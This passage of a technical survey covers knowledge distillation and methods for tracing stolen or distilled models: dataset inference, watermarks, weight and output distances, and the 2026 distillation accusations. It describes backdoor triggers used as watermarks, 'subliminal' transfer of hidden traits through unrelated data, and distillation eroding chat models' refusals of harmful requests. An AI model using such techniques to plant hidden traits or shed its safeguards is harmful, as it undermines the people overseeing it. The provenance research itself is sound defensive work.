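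A student can match its teacher closely on easy tasks. In one of Stanton and colleagues' experiments, a small model for recognizing handwritten digits agreed with its teacher more than 99% of the time when distilled on enough images of handwritten characters. But closer agreement doesn't always make a student more accurate. In another experiment, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and adding synthetic images to the distillation data increased its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy.

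Two language models that predict the same language well will agree on most tokens, so most of the resemblance between a student and its teacher doesn't come from distillation. Anshumann and colleagues measured this resemblance with speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. Llama 3 8B accepted 73.4% of the tokens drafted by a distilled student with 3 billion weights, and 71.1% of those drafted by a model of the same size trained on the same text without a teacher. For students with 300 million weights and a smaller teacher, distillation raised acceptance from about 60% to 62%, but training on ten times as much text without distillation raised it to 64.6%.

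Ramesh and colleagues found the same gap in reasoning tasks. Their students agreed with the largest teacher on up to 94.5% of answers to simple arithmetic problems, but the students that agreed most didn't perform best. On school mathematics problems, a student's score had almost no correlation (0.01) with how much its written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's.

Distillation does pass on mistakes, however. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested classifiers that sort particle sprays from a collider. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. Whether that is enough to identify the teacher depends on the test.

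### How size, teacher and data set the result

The largest controlled study of these effects is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They distilled language models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula for the student's loss on ordinary text:

$$L_S = L_T + m\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}.$$

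$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ the number of weights in the student, and $D_S$ the number of tokens used for distillation. The other letters in the bracket are fitted constants. A bigger student or more text brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The multiplier $m$ depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved alone, and grows as the teacher improves. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%. It always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, although in some runs the student did better than the teacher.

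The teacher's size and training length matter only through their effect on its loss. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, and past a certain point the second rises more than the first falls, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. In every case they measured, the KL divergence between student and teacher grew as the teacher got better. A student of a very strong stolen model may therefore resemble its teacher less than a student of a mediocre model resembles its own.

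In Ramesh and colleagues' tests on Qwen 2.5 models, distillation raised the average mathematics score of a student with half a billion weights by 10.4%, but it raised the score of a student with 7 billion weights by only 0.2%. A teacher that had not been trained in the subject lowered a student's score by up to 40%.

Ordinary training always catches up with distillation, given enough text and computing power. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient only when these are limited, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A thief meets the second condition, because the stolen model can serve as the teacher and someone else paid to train it.

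### What the student loses

A student can lose some of the original's behaviour without this showing in its average score. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) cites tests that changed the inputs to distilled programming models in ways that shouldn't affect the result. The tests found differences in behaviour of up to 62% that weren't visible in accuracy scores.

Facts are harder to pass on than skills, at least with some methods. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used it to teach Qwen3-4B to look up numbers in a memorised table and chain the results together. The student followed every step in the right format but got most of the numbers wrong, such as 0135 instead of 8135.

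A likely reason is that this method used the reverse KL divergence as its loss, which weights each token by the student's probability. Suppose the student gives the right digit a probability of 0.1%, the teacher gives it 95%, and both put the rest on the same wrong digit. The slope of the loss for the right digit is only about −0.01, so training barely raises the student's probability for it. With the ordinary (forward) KL divergence, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability, the slope is about −0.95. In the same experiment, a student trained with forward KL did learn the numbers.

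A further problem with rare facts is that the teacher's own predictions about them are often uncertain. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) sorted facts by a teacher's certainty and found that a smaller model had learned 67% of those in the most certain fifth and 5% of those in the least certain fifth. The smaller model had learned from ordinary text, so the result doesn't show that distillation lost the facts, but it does show that the teacher is least helpful for the facts a small model is most likely to lack.

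Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can also suffer. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher answered algebra questions with an average confidence of 74.5% but was right only 44.7% of the time. Its student had a confidence of 48% and was right 26.6% of the time, so it kept most of the teacher's overconfidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes another cause. If the teacher is given evidence that the student lacks, the student learns to express more certainty than its own evidence supports. Neither problem is inevitable. In Anshumann and colleagues' experiments, a student of a well-calibrated teacher had a calibration error of only 0.7% when it learned from the full probabilities, but 10.6% when it learned from only the top three.

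A student that starts from random weights doesn't learn an ability that never shows in the teacher's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small language model on English and Korean and then suppressed its Korean. A little more training on Korean text quickly restored the ability, so it was still in the weights. When they distilled the suppressed model into a student with random weights, the student kept the English but learned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model had, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any. The results were similar when they suppressed multiplication and division in a model that could also add and subtract. By contrast, Hinton and colleagues' student could learn about threes because the teacher's answers for other digits contained traces of them.

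The evidence on safeguards comes from students that already had some before distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made chat models from several families more willing to comply with harmful requests, an effect similar to that of harmless fine-tuning. This doesn't show whether a student that starts with random weights, and so has no refusals to lose, would learn its teacher's refusals. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies as evidence that distillation can also change a model's social biases in ways that standard scores don't reveal.

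### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers told a language model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy then preferred owls too.

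*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats and Qwen2.5-7B. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference, did so in 2.9%. The student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats did so in 91.1%.

Another experiment used a digit reader with extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits, and the student learned only to reproduce the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. When both started from the same random weights, the student classified 75.2% of real digits correctly, although its training included no digits or labels. With different starting weights, it classified 9.5% correctly, no better than guessing.

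The mathematics of a single small step explains why the starting point matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights, $\theta_0+d$ the teacher's weights, and $J$ the table of slopes that shows how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. One training step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}Jd$. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is

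$$\langle d,\ \eta J^{\top}Jd\rangle=\eta\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ge 0,$$

whatever the inputs are. So imitating the teacher on anything pulls the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least never away from them. With different starting weights, the teacher's slopes and the student's no longer match, and the argument fails.

Later work found that a shared start helps but isn't necessary in language models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small base models a preference for an animal and trained students on numbers those models produced. The table gives the median rise in percentage points among students whose preference rose above that of every control, with the share of all students that did so in brackets.

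| Teacher and student | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 35.3 (97%) | 9.6 (86%) |
| Same random start, different text or order | 6.0 (47%) | 2.1 (37%) |
| Different random start, same text or order | 1.9 (16%) | 3.4 (48%) |
| Both different | 0.8 (19%) | 2.5 (37%) |

Starting from the same trained model made the biggest difference to how much of the teacher's preference a student acquired. In OLMo, sharing only the initial random weights was no better than sharing nothing. Part of the signal is in how often each number appears, because a teacher with a preference uses some numbers more often than others. When the researchers replaced every number with a random draw from the teacher's frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but the OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

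When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, the preference passed to every type of student in the table, with no consistent advantage for identical models. Removing animal names from the probabilities greatly weakened the effect, so the students had mostly been learning from a slightly raised probability of words such as "bear". A thief who has the weights can get these probabilities, so a student whose starting weights are unrelated to the teacher's could still inherit small preferences. These experiments tested only simple traits, such as favourite animals, trees and colours. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked seven traits over repeated rounds of distillation, and they mostly faded or held steady.

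In practice, the teacher and student are also quite likely to share a starting point. If the stolen model is a fine-tuned Llama and the thief distils it into the public version of the same Llama, both models have the same ancestor, and a match between their weights could come from that ancestor alone, as with Llama3-V.

### What distillation costs

The student needs its own training run, and the teacher has to process all the text as well. For a teacher with $N_T$ weights and a student with $N_S$ weights, the usual rule of thumb puts the number of arithmetic operations for $D$ tokens at about

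$$6N_SD+2N_TD.$$

If the two models are the same size, distillation takes a third more computation than ordinary training on the same text. For a teacher of 8 billion weights and a student of 3 billion, the formula gives 1.9 times the computation, and Anshumann and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.77 times.

Suppose the teacher and student each have 8 billion weights and the student trains on 160 billion tokens, or 20 per weight. Distillation would then take about 10²² operations. A graphics card that performs 400 trillion operations a second would need about 300 days, and 64 such cards would need about five days. Small models today often train on trillions of tokens. With 5 trillion, the same 64 cards would need nearly five months.

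Fine-tuning an existing public model on the teacher's answers takes far less compute than training a student from scratch. Ramesh and colleagues did it with adapters on a single GPU, using between 10,000 and 15,000 examples per task type. But most of such a student's knowledge comes from the public model. Adding noise takes even less compute. For a model with 8 billion weights, it requires one random number and one addition per weight, which a single GPU can finish in seconds.

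## Can a distilled model be traced back to its source?

Tests that compare weights fail on a student that started from fresh random weights, because distillation doesn't copy any of the teacher's weights. Matching up the neurons first doesn't help, since the student's neurons have no counterparts in the teacher.

Looking for mistakes that the student shares with its teacher often works poorly, because many students don't match their teachers closely enough. The owner can instead test whether the suspect model learned, directly or indirectly, from the owner's training data. The owner can also plan ahead by embedding a watermark that transfers to the student through the teacher's outputs.

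### Signs of the owner's training data

Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary, the line where its label changes, away from the training examples. A student that imitates the classifier should pick up some of this extra distance, even if it never saw the examples. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) bases a test on this idea.

1. The owner measures how far an image lies from the boundary. If the model returns only labels, the owner adds a small random change to the image, keeps adding the same change until the label flips, and counts the steps. Thirty such walks in different directions give 30 numbers for each image. With the model's file, the owner can search directly for the smallest change that produces each wrong label.
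2. The owner does this on the original model, for some of its training images and for some images it has never seen. A small network then learns to tell the two groups apart from their 30 numbers.
3. The owner repeats the measurements on the suspect, with equally many images from each group, and the small network scores every image.
4. A t-test, the standard check for a difference between two averages, compares the scores. Its p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the suspect treated both groups alike. If the p-value is below a limit that the owner set in advance, the owner calls the suspect stolen. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

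The effect on any one image is tiny. Maini and colleagues calculate it for a simple linear classifier whose inputs each contain 900 numbers of pure noise with variance σ². Training leaves a trace of each example's noise in the weights. When the classifier is given the same example again, the noise lines up with that trace, which moves the example on average 900σ² further from the boundary than an unseen example. With 50,000 training examples, though, the traces of all the others nearly hide this effect, and someone guessing whether a particular example was in the training set would be right only 52.6% of the time. Unlike an outsider, the owner has the whole training set, and averaging over it would reduce the chance of a mistake to about 10⁻²⁶.

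Maini and colleagues then copied large image classifiers in several ways. The table shows the p-values when the owner saw only the suspect model's labels and used ten private images.

| Origin of the suspect | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuning of the copied weights | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Distillation on the owner's training images | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Distillation on other images, from probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
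| Distillation on other images, from labels | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Distillation on synthetic images | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Independent training | 0.675 | 1 |

A thief who has the weights but not the training data would have to distill the model using other images or synthetic ones, and the evidence is weakest in those cases. Using more private images strengthens the evidence. In most of the experiments, fewer than 50 were enough for a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The owner has to reveal these images as evidence, and checking 100 of them takes up to 30,000 queries. The owner doesn't need to prepare anything in advance, so the test also works for models that are already on the market.

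However, dataset inference can wrongly identify independently trained models as copies. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Model Stealing via Verifying Embedded External Features*, randomly split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves and trained a different type of network on each. Although the networks shared no training images, the test flagged each as a copy of the other, with p-values of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. Li and colleagues attribute this to networks learning similar features from similar images.

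That may not be the whole explanation, because a network trained on neither group of images should respond similarly to both if they are random samples from the same source. The two groups may have differed in some other way, such as how typical their images were. Whatever the cause, an owner should try the test on independent models trained on similar data before trusting its p-values.

### Restyled training images

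Li and colleagues propose a mark that the owner plants before release. They first tested whether an ordinary backdoor would survive distillation. They trained a network to give a preset label to any image containing a small secret pattern, which it did 98% of the time. They then distilled it on synthetic images, and the student gave the preset label only 4% of the time. The synthetic images probably never contained the pattern, so the student had little chance to learn the response. The student was also a poor copy in general, with 70% accuracy against its teacher's 90%.

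Their own method changes the style of some training images and leaves the labels correct.

1. The owner redraws 10% of the training images in the style of an oil painting, using a program that transfers the style of one picture to another, and trains the model on these together with the other 90%.
2. The owner trains a second, clean model of the same design on the original images only.
3. For each restyled image, the owner computes the gradient of the loss in both models and keeps only its sign, plus or minus, for each weight. A further classifier learns to tell the marked model's signs from the clean model's.
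4. The owner computes the signs for the suspect. A t-test on ten restyled images checks whether the classifier mistakes the suspect for the marked model more often than it does the clean one.

This requires the suspect's file because the owner needs its gradients, which show how the suspect responds to restyled images. The owner doesn't compare the suspect's weights with the original's, since a student with entirely new weights can still respond as its teacher did. If the suspect has a different design, its list of gradient signs has a different length, so the owner first has to train a marked and a clean model of that design.

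The table compares p-values for three tests on CIFAR-10, again with ten images each. The backdoor here is a white square in the corner of the image.

| Origin of the suspect | Backdoor | Dataset inference | Restyled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the owner's training images | 0.32 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Distillation on other images, from probabilities | 0.23 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Distillation on other images, from labels | 0.20 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
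| Distillation on synthetic images | 0.22 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Independent training | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The restyled images lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by only 0.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues also distilled a student from the marked model, then distilled a second student of a different design from the first. The mark was still detectable in the second student, with a p-value of 0.01.

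Both the style and the gradients contribute to the result. When the researchers put a white square on the images instead of restyling them, the p-value after distillation on the owner's images rose from 10⁻⁷ to 0.17. A style covers the whole image, so it probably affects more of what the network learns. When they tested for the ordinary backdoor using gradients instead of labels, its p-value fell from 0.32 to 10⁻³. A student can therefore carry traces of a mark that don't appear in its answers, so an owner has good reason to ask for the model file even when the weights won't match. The method also risks false accusations, since an independently trained model that had learned from many paintings might be hard to tell from a marked one.

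### A wave in the probabilities

An owner who sells access to a classifier can also put the mark into its answers. But a careful imitator may train the student on the average of several teachers' probabilities, which often gives a better student anyway. Suppose one of four teachers has the planted answer "automobile" for a picture. That teacher gives "automobile" a probability of 0.95, while the other three give it 0.05 and give "ship" 0.80. The average is 0.275 for "automobile" and about 0.60 for "ship", so the student learns to answer "ship" and the mark disappears from its labels. Using several marked teachers doesn't preserve the marks either, because their planted answers differ.

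Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, use a signal that shrinks under averaging but keeps its shape. The owner chooses a label, a frequency $f$ and a random direction $v$, and keeps all three secret. Multiplying the numbers in an input $x$ by those in $v$ and adding up the results gives a single number, $p(x)$. The owner then changes the probability $q$ of the chosen label to

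$$\hat q=\frac{q+\varepsilon\,\bigl(1+\cos(f\,p(x))\bigr)}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

The other labels share an opposite wave, so the probabilities still add up to 1. With ε = 0.05, a probability of 0.80 becomes a value between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the input. A customer sees nothing odd in any single answer. The owner also trains the model with these altered probabilities so that it adapts to them and loses less accuracy.

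A student that imitates the altered probabilities also learns the wave. To look for it, the owner sends the suspect model a sample of inputs, computes $p(x)$ for each and keeps those where the chosen label has a high probability. The owner then uses a standard calculation to measure how strongly the suspect's probabilities rise and fall at each frequency. A student of the marked model should show a peak at the secret frequency.

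If the thief averages the answers of eight teachers, the wave keeps its frequency but is only an eighth as high. The other teachers are unlikely to produce a wave at that frequency in that direction, so the owner can compensate by using more inputs. Charette and colleagues reliably found the mark with 100 usable answers when there was one teacher, and with 1,000 when there were eight. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that the wave is stronger in a student that fits its teachers more closely, so an imitator can't easily remove it without losing quality. Several owners can each look for their own mark in the same student, because each has a different secret direction.

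This mark works much better against theft through an interface than against theft of the weights. The owner should test the suspect model on inputs that were used to distill it, which an owner who sells access can take from the log of past queries. A thief who runs a stolen file privately leaves no log and can use software that doesn't add the wave. The owner also needs the suspect model's probabilities, and many interfaces return only a label or text.

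### Marks in written answers

If a student model returns only text, the watermark has to be in that text. The French watermark described earlier favours certain tokens. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in sentence structure instead.

The owner picks a subject area, here school mathematics, and writes four secret templates for the final sentence of an answer. A template describes how the parts of the sentence's meaning fit together, not its wording. One fits any sentence saying that a result comes to some number after some calculation, whatever the number and the verbs. Another language model writes answers that follow the templates, and a program discards those that don't fit closely enough. The owner then fine-tunes their own model on 500 of these answers and 500 ordinary ones on general subjects. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new mathematics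 questions, and an AI judge counts how many of the final sentences fit a template.

Three unmarked models produced no matches in 100 answers each. That doesn't prove that their true rate is zero, since a model with a rate of 2.95% would also have about a 5% chance of producing none. Sun and colleagues therefore allow for a rate of 2.95% and add a margin for luck:

$$100\times 0.0295+\sqrt{\tfrac{100}{2}\ln 1000}\approx 21.5.$$

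A suspect model with at least 22 matches counts as a copy, and the false positive rate is below 0.1% if the assumptions hold. The marked version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, scored 98.

To test distillation, the researchers trained a student on 1,000 answers from this marked model. When only 50 of the questions were about mathematics and 950 were general, the student produced 57 matches, well above the threshold. With more mathematics questions, the count levelled off at around 90. The test failed when there were no mathematics questions, so the student inherits the mark only if the thief asks about the marked subject.

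Five rival methods failed at every proportion of mathematics, from none to 80%. They included versions of Nasery and colleagues' planted pairs and of the French watermark, which Sun and colleagues adapted to mathematics. The planted pairs had almost no chance, because a thief who doesn't know the secret questions won't ask them, so the student never sees the planted answers. The token watermark is present in every mathematics answer, but only faintly. The student trained for fewer than 50 steps, which may have been enough to learn a habit of phrasing but too few to learn a slight preference among thousands of tokens. The watermark might have transferred better in a longer distillation.

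The experiment has other limits. The student was an existing language model fine-tuned through a LoRA adapter, so the experiment did not test a student trained from scratch. The threshold is based on only three unmarked models, and an independently trained model that happened to end its answers in the same way would look like a copy. An owner can reduce this risk by checking the templates against many more models before release.

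A strong mark can also make the owner's product worse. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, reproduced the French watermark in Llama 3.1 8B and had the model write stories from 500 French prompts. The model's accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64% to 61%. But the perplexity of its stories, as measured by a larger model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and the average score an AI judge gave them fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. The loss was much bigger than Gloaguen and colleagues had reported. Hwang and colleagues also found that the figure the earlier paper gave as perplexity was actually the average uncertainty of the model's own predictions.

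The damage comes from favouring every green token so strongly that a fairly unlikely word can replace the model's first choice. Text watermarks need this strength because a reader may have only one short answer to check, but a model's owner who pools thousands of answers can use a much weaker signal.

Hwang and colleagues therefore raise only those green tokens whose scores are already close to the highest. To check a suspect model, the owner runs its answers through the original model, finds the positions where the top two tokens were nearly tied, and counts green tokens only there. In one setting, the marked model's perplexity was 2% above the original's, compared with 11% when the researchers raised randomly chosen green tokens with the same total probability. The near-tie mark was too weak to detect in 256 tokens but became clear with more text.

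The researchers tested whether the sparser mark survives fine-tuning, pruning and rounding, but not whether it passes to a student that a thief distils from the marked model. A sparser mark leaves less for the student to learn, so the student might need to train on many more of the marked model's answers to pick it up.

### The accusations of 2026

The best-known claims of unauthorised distillation rest instead on evidence of how accounts used the source model. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The alleged distillation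 took place through an interface, and Anthropic didn't accuse the companies of stealing weights.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It identified the companies from its access records:

- For DeepSeek, Anthropic found accounts with synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and traced them to particular researchers through data attached to their requests.
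- For Moonshot, such data matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- For MiniMax, the timing fitted the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic also points to hundreds of coordinated accounts that together sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times.

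If the records are as Anthropic describes them, they are strong evidence of who sent the queries and fairly strong evidence of why. They don't show how much any released model learned from the answers, and Anthropic reports no tests of the student models. It also summarises its records without publishing them, so outsiders can't check the attribution. If the weights were stolen, however, the thief can run the teacher on private machines, where the owner has no access records, so the student itself may be the only evidence of distillation.

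In April, the White House made the accusation too, and OpenAI had by then made similar ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused, and gives more detail about which models were trained on data from which others. It says, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. It also describes how the companies allegedly got access, through cloud providers, resellers known as "transfer stations", and premium subscriptions that teams of developers shared.

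The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list teachers, periods and skills but don't cite any test of the students. The advisory also says that DeepSeek gathered data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the listed sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 itself came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or the period may be wrong.

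The advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. A company could also plant a mark in those answers and then look for it in the student. Sun and colleagues' student needed only 1,000 answers, far fewer than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. But a commercial model also learns from a vast amount of other text, which could dilute the mark.

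The Chinese government rejected the advisory the next day. The foreign ministry urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, and says that leading companies routinely use it on their own models. But it accuses the three companies of using false accounts to distil a competitor's model against its terms.

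## How do the three disguises compare on the same measurements?

The tests described so far measured each disguise on a different scale, so their results don't show directly which disguise hides a copy best. Ritch applied a single weight distance, called Spanner, to noisy copies, further-trained copies and distilled students. Ritch also measured how much the models' outputs differed for many of the same kinds of relationship.

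### An angle for weights, a sampling test for outputs

Spanner describes every layer by its effect on the tokens that both models share, such as how strongly attention links one token to another. This lets it compare models with different sizes and vocabularies, whose weights can't be matched one by one.

Each description is a long list of numbers, or a direction in a very large space. The directions of all of a model's layers span a flat region of that space, just as two arrows span a plane. The Spanner distance $D$ is the angle between two models' regions. It is 0 if the regions coincide and π/2, or about 1.57, if they have nothing in common. If the models have $r_A$ and $r_B$ distinct layers and their regions overlap by the equivalent of $s$ layers, then

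$$\cos D=\frac{s}{\sqrt{r_A r_B}}.$$

For example, Ritch removed 4 of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The formula gives 24/√(28 × 24), or 0.926, which corresponds to an angle of 0.388. The measured distance was also 0.388.

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted their output distance from population genetics. The examiner takes 128 unfinished passages of mathematical text and has each model continue each passage 32 times. Only the first four characters of a continuation count, so the models needn't divide text into the same tokens. If $P_1(a|g)$ is the share of the first model's continuations of passage $g$ that begin with $a$, the similarity is

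$$S=\frac{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a|g)\,P_2(a|g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a}P_1(a|g)^2\,\sum_{g,a}P_2(a|g)^2}}$$

and the distance is $-\ln S$. Suppose there is only one passage, which the first model continues with "noon" 60% of the time and "nine" 40% of the time, while the second model does the reverse. The similarity is 0.92 and the distance 0.08. If the models never gave the same continuation, the similarity would be zero and the distance infinite, so this scale has no upper limit.

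### Noise and training on the weight scale

Ritch added noise to Qwen3-1.7B at relative levels from 0.01% to 10% and measured the KL divergence between the original's next-token probabilities and the noisy copy's on Wikipedia text. Across this range, the squared distance divided by the KL divergence stayed between 0.080 and 0.082. We would expect this if both grow with the square of the noise, as the small-noise approximation predicts.

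Because the ratio is constant, a thief can't use noise to move the weights further from the original without changing the outputs in proportion. At the same ratio, a distance of 1 would require a KL divergence of about 12, roughly the most that could result from replacing the model with one that picks at random from 150,000 tokens. The ratio would surely change before the distance reached 1, but the model would be useless long before its weights looked unrelated to the original.

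Light fine-tuning moves the weights even less. A small model was 0.0046 from its parent after 10 training steps and 0.0176 after 100. Ten times as many steps increased the distance 3.8 times, close to the 3.2 times expected from steps in random directions, so most of the movement seems to have cancelled out. Storing a model in 8 bits moved its weights 0.020, slightly further than the 100 training steps did.

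For longer training, Ritch used saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M. The squared distance between a checkpoint and the finished model was nearly proportional to the sum of the learning rates of all the remaining training steps. A straight line accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). The distance therefore gives a rough estimate of how much training separates two versions of a model, although this test covers only one small model.

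The angle between two models' weights can't exceed 1.57, so it eventually stops indicating how much training has taken place. The two Pythia runs that started from the same weights and ended up almost unrelated were 0.38 apart after 512 steps and 1.46 apart after 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. Weights change especially fast at the start of training, so a thief who continues training a finished model would probably need longer to erase its origin.

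### Where weights and outputs disagree

The table shows the median distance between models for each kind of relationship. Ritch gives no output distances for the noisy copies, so the closest substitute is rounding, which behaves much like noise. Some rows have two pair counts, the first for weights and the second for outputs, because three of the teachers were closed models whose weights Ritch couldn't examine.

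| Relationship | Pairs | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and copy rounded to 8 bits | 1 | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| Original and copy rounded to 3 bits | 1 | 0.528 | 0.851 |
| Parent and fine-tuned copy | 59 | 0.141 | 0.249 |
| Parent and copy after continued pretraining | 9 | 1.441 | 0.430 |
| Teacher and distilled student | 4 / 7 | 1.568 | 0.987 |
| Original and copy pruned, then distilled | 2 | 1.565 | 0.441 |
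| Unrelated models from different labs | 2,625 | 1.568 | 1.159 |

Fine-tuned copies stay close to their parents on both the weight and output scales. After long continued pretraining, a copy's weights look almost unrelated to its parent's on the weight scale, but its outputs are still much closer to the parent's than an unrelated model's are.

The scale compresses differences close to a right angle. The cosine of 1.441 is about 0.13, while that of 1.568 is about 0.003, so the typical copy after continued pretraining still overlaps with its parent about 45 times as much as an unrelated model does. Ritch also ran Spanner on the 60 related pairs that Zeng and colleagues assembled to test AWM. At a false positive rate of 1%, Spanner missed only two pairs, and neither was among the ten with continued pretraining. One of the two was probably mislabelled in the benchmark.

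Output distance is not a reliable test of individual models, even if related models have closer outputs on average. Ritch tried to distinguish 83 pairs, each a model and its documented parent, from pairs of models from different labs. At a false positive rate of 1%, weight distance identified 82 of the 83 pairs, while output distance identified only 55. Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem with another measure of output differences, by which CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models were.

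The two distances rank pairs of models in a similar order while the weights still visibly overlap. The rank correlation between them was 0.75 for pairs with a weight distance below 1.5, and 0.33 for pairs above that. An examiner therefore learns most from using both tests when the models' weights look unrelated. Most of the models compared are small, and Ritch cautions that larger ones might require changes to the method.

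### What happens after distillation

On Spanner's scale, the median weight distance between a distilled student and its teacher is 1.568, the same as for unrelated models. This is what we would expect, although it comes from only four pairs. The students started from existing base models, and their median weight distance from those was only 0.478. Spanner therefore correctly links a student to the model it started from, but not to the one it imitated.

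In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) measured all three disguises with the same weight-based score, under more controlled conditions. They trained two small networks and made 15 altered copies of each, using noise, fine-tuning on the same or a different task, pruning and rounding. They also trained six distilled students and 16 independent networks. To calculate the score, they multiplied together the matrices within each block of a network, removed a pattern that training produces in any network of this kind, and compared what remained. Altered copies scored close to 1, while students and independent networks scored close to 0, with no overlap between the two groups.

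Thakur and Khoury got the same clean separation with language models of about 30 million weights, although they didn't test noise. Their result shows that the gap between altering a copy and distilling it isn't specific to Spanner. But the networks were tiny and the further training was short, so it doesn't show how well the score would work after training on trillions of tokens.

More surprisingly, the outputs of Ritch's students were no closer to their teachers' outputs than those of the base models they started from. The median distance from the teachers was 0.987 for the students and 0.796 for the base models. With only seven pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.45 to 1.73 for the students and 0.41 to 1.74 for the base models), so these results don't show that distillation pushes models apart. But a student's score of 0.987 wouldn't help an owner, especially since unrelated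 models from the same lab had a median of 0.779.

One possible reason is that the test uses only four characters of each continuation, too few to show how a model builds a sentence or an argument. Yax and colleagues also note that chat interfaces add hidden text to the prompt, which distorts the comparison, and that training on similar data can make unrelated models look alike. Their family tree placed the independently developed OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW models near each other, probably because all three were trained on versions of the same web archive.

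Longer answers can contain much clearer traces of a teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, examined models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Their method, SCOUT, uses only text:

1. The examiner collects answers to the same questions from the suspect and from several possible teachers, and replaces each word with its part of speech. "The small model", for example, becomes article, adjective, noun.
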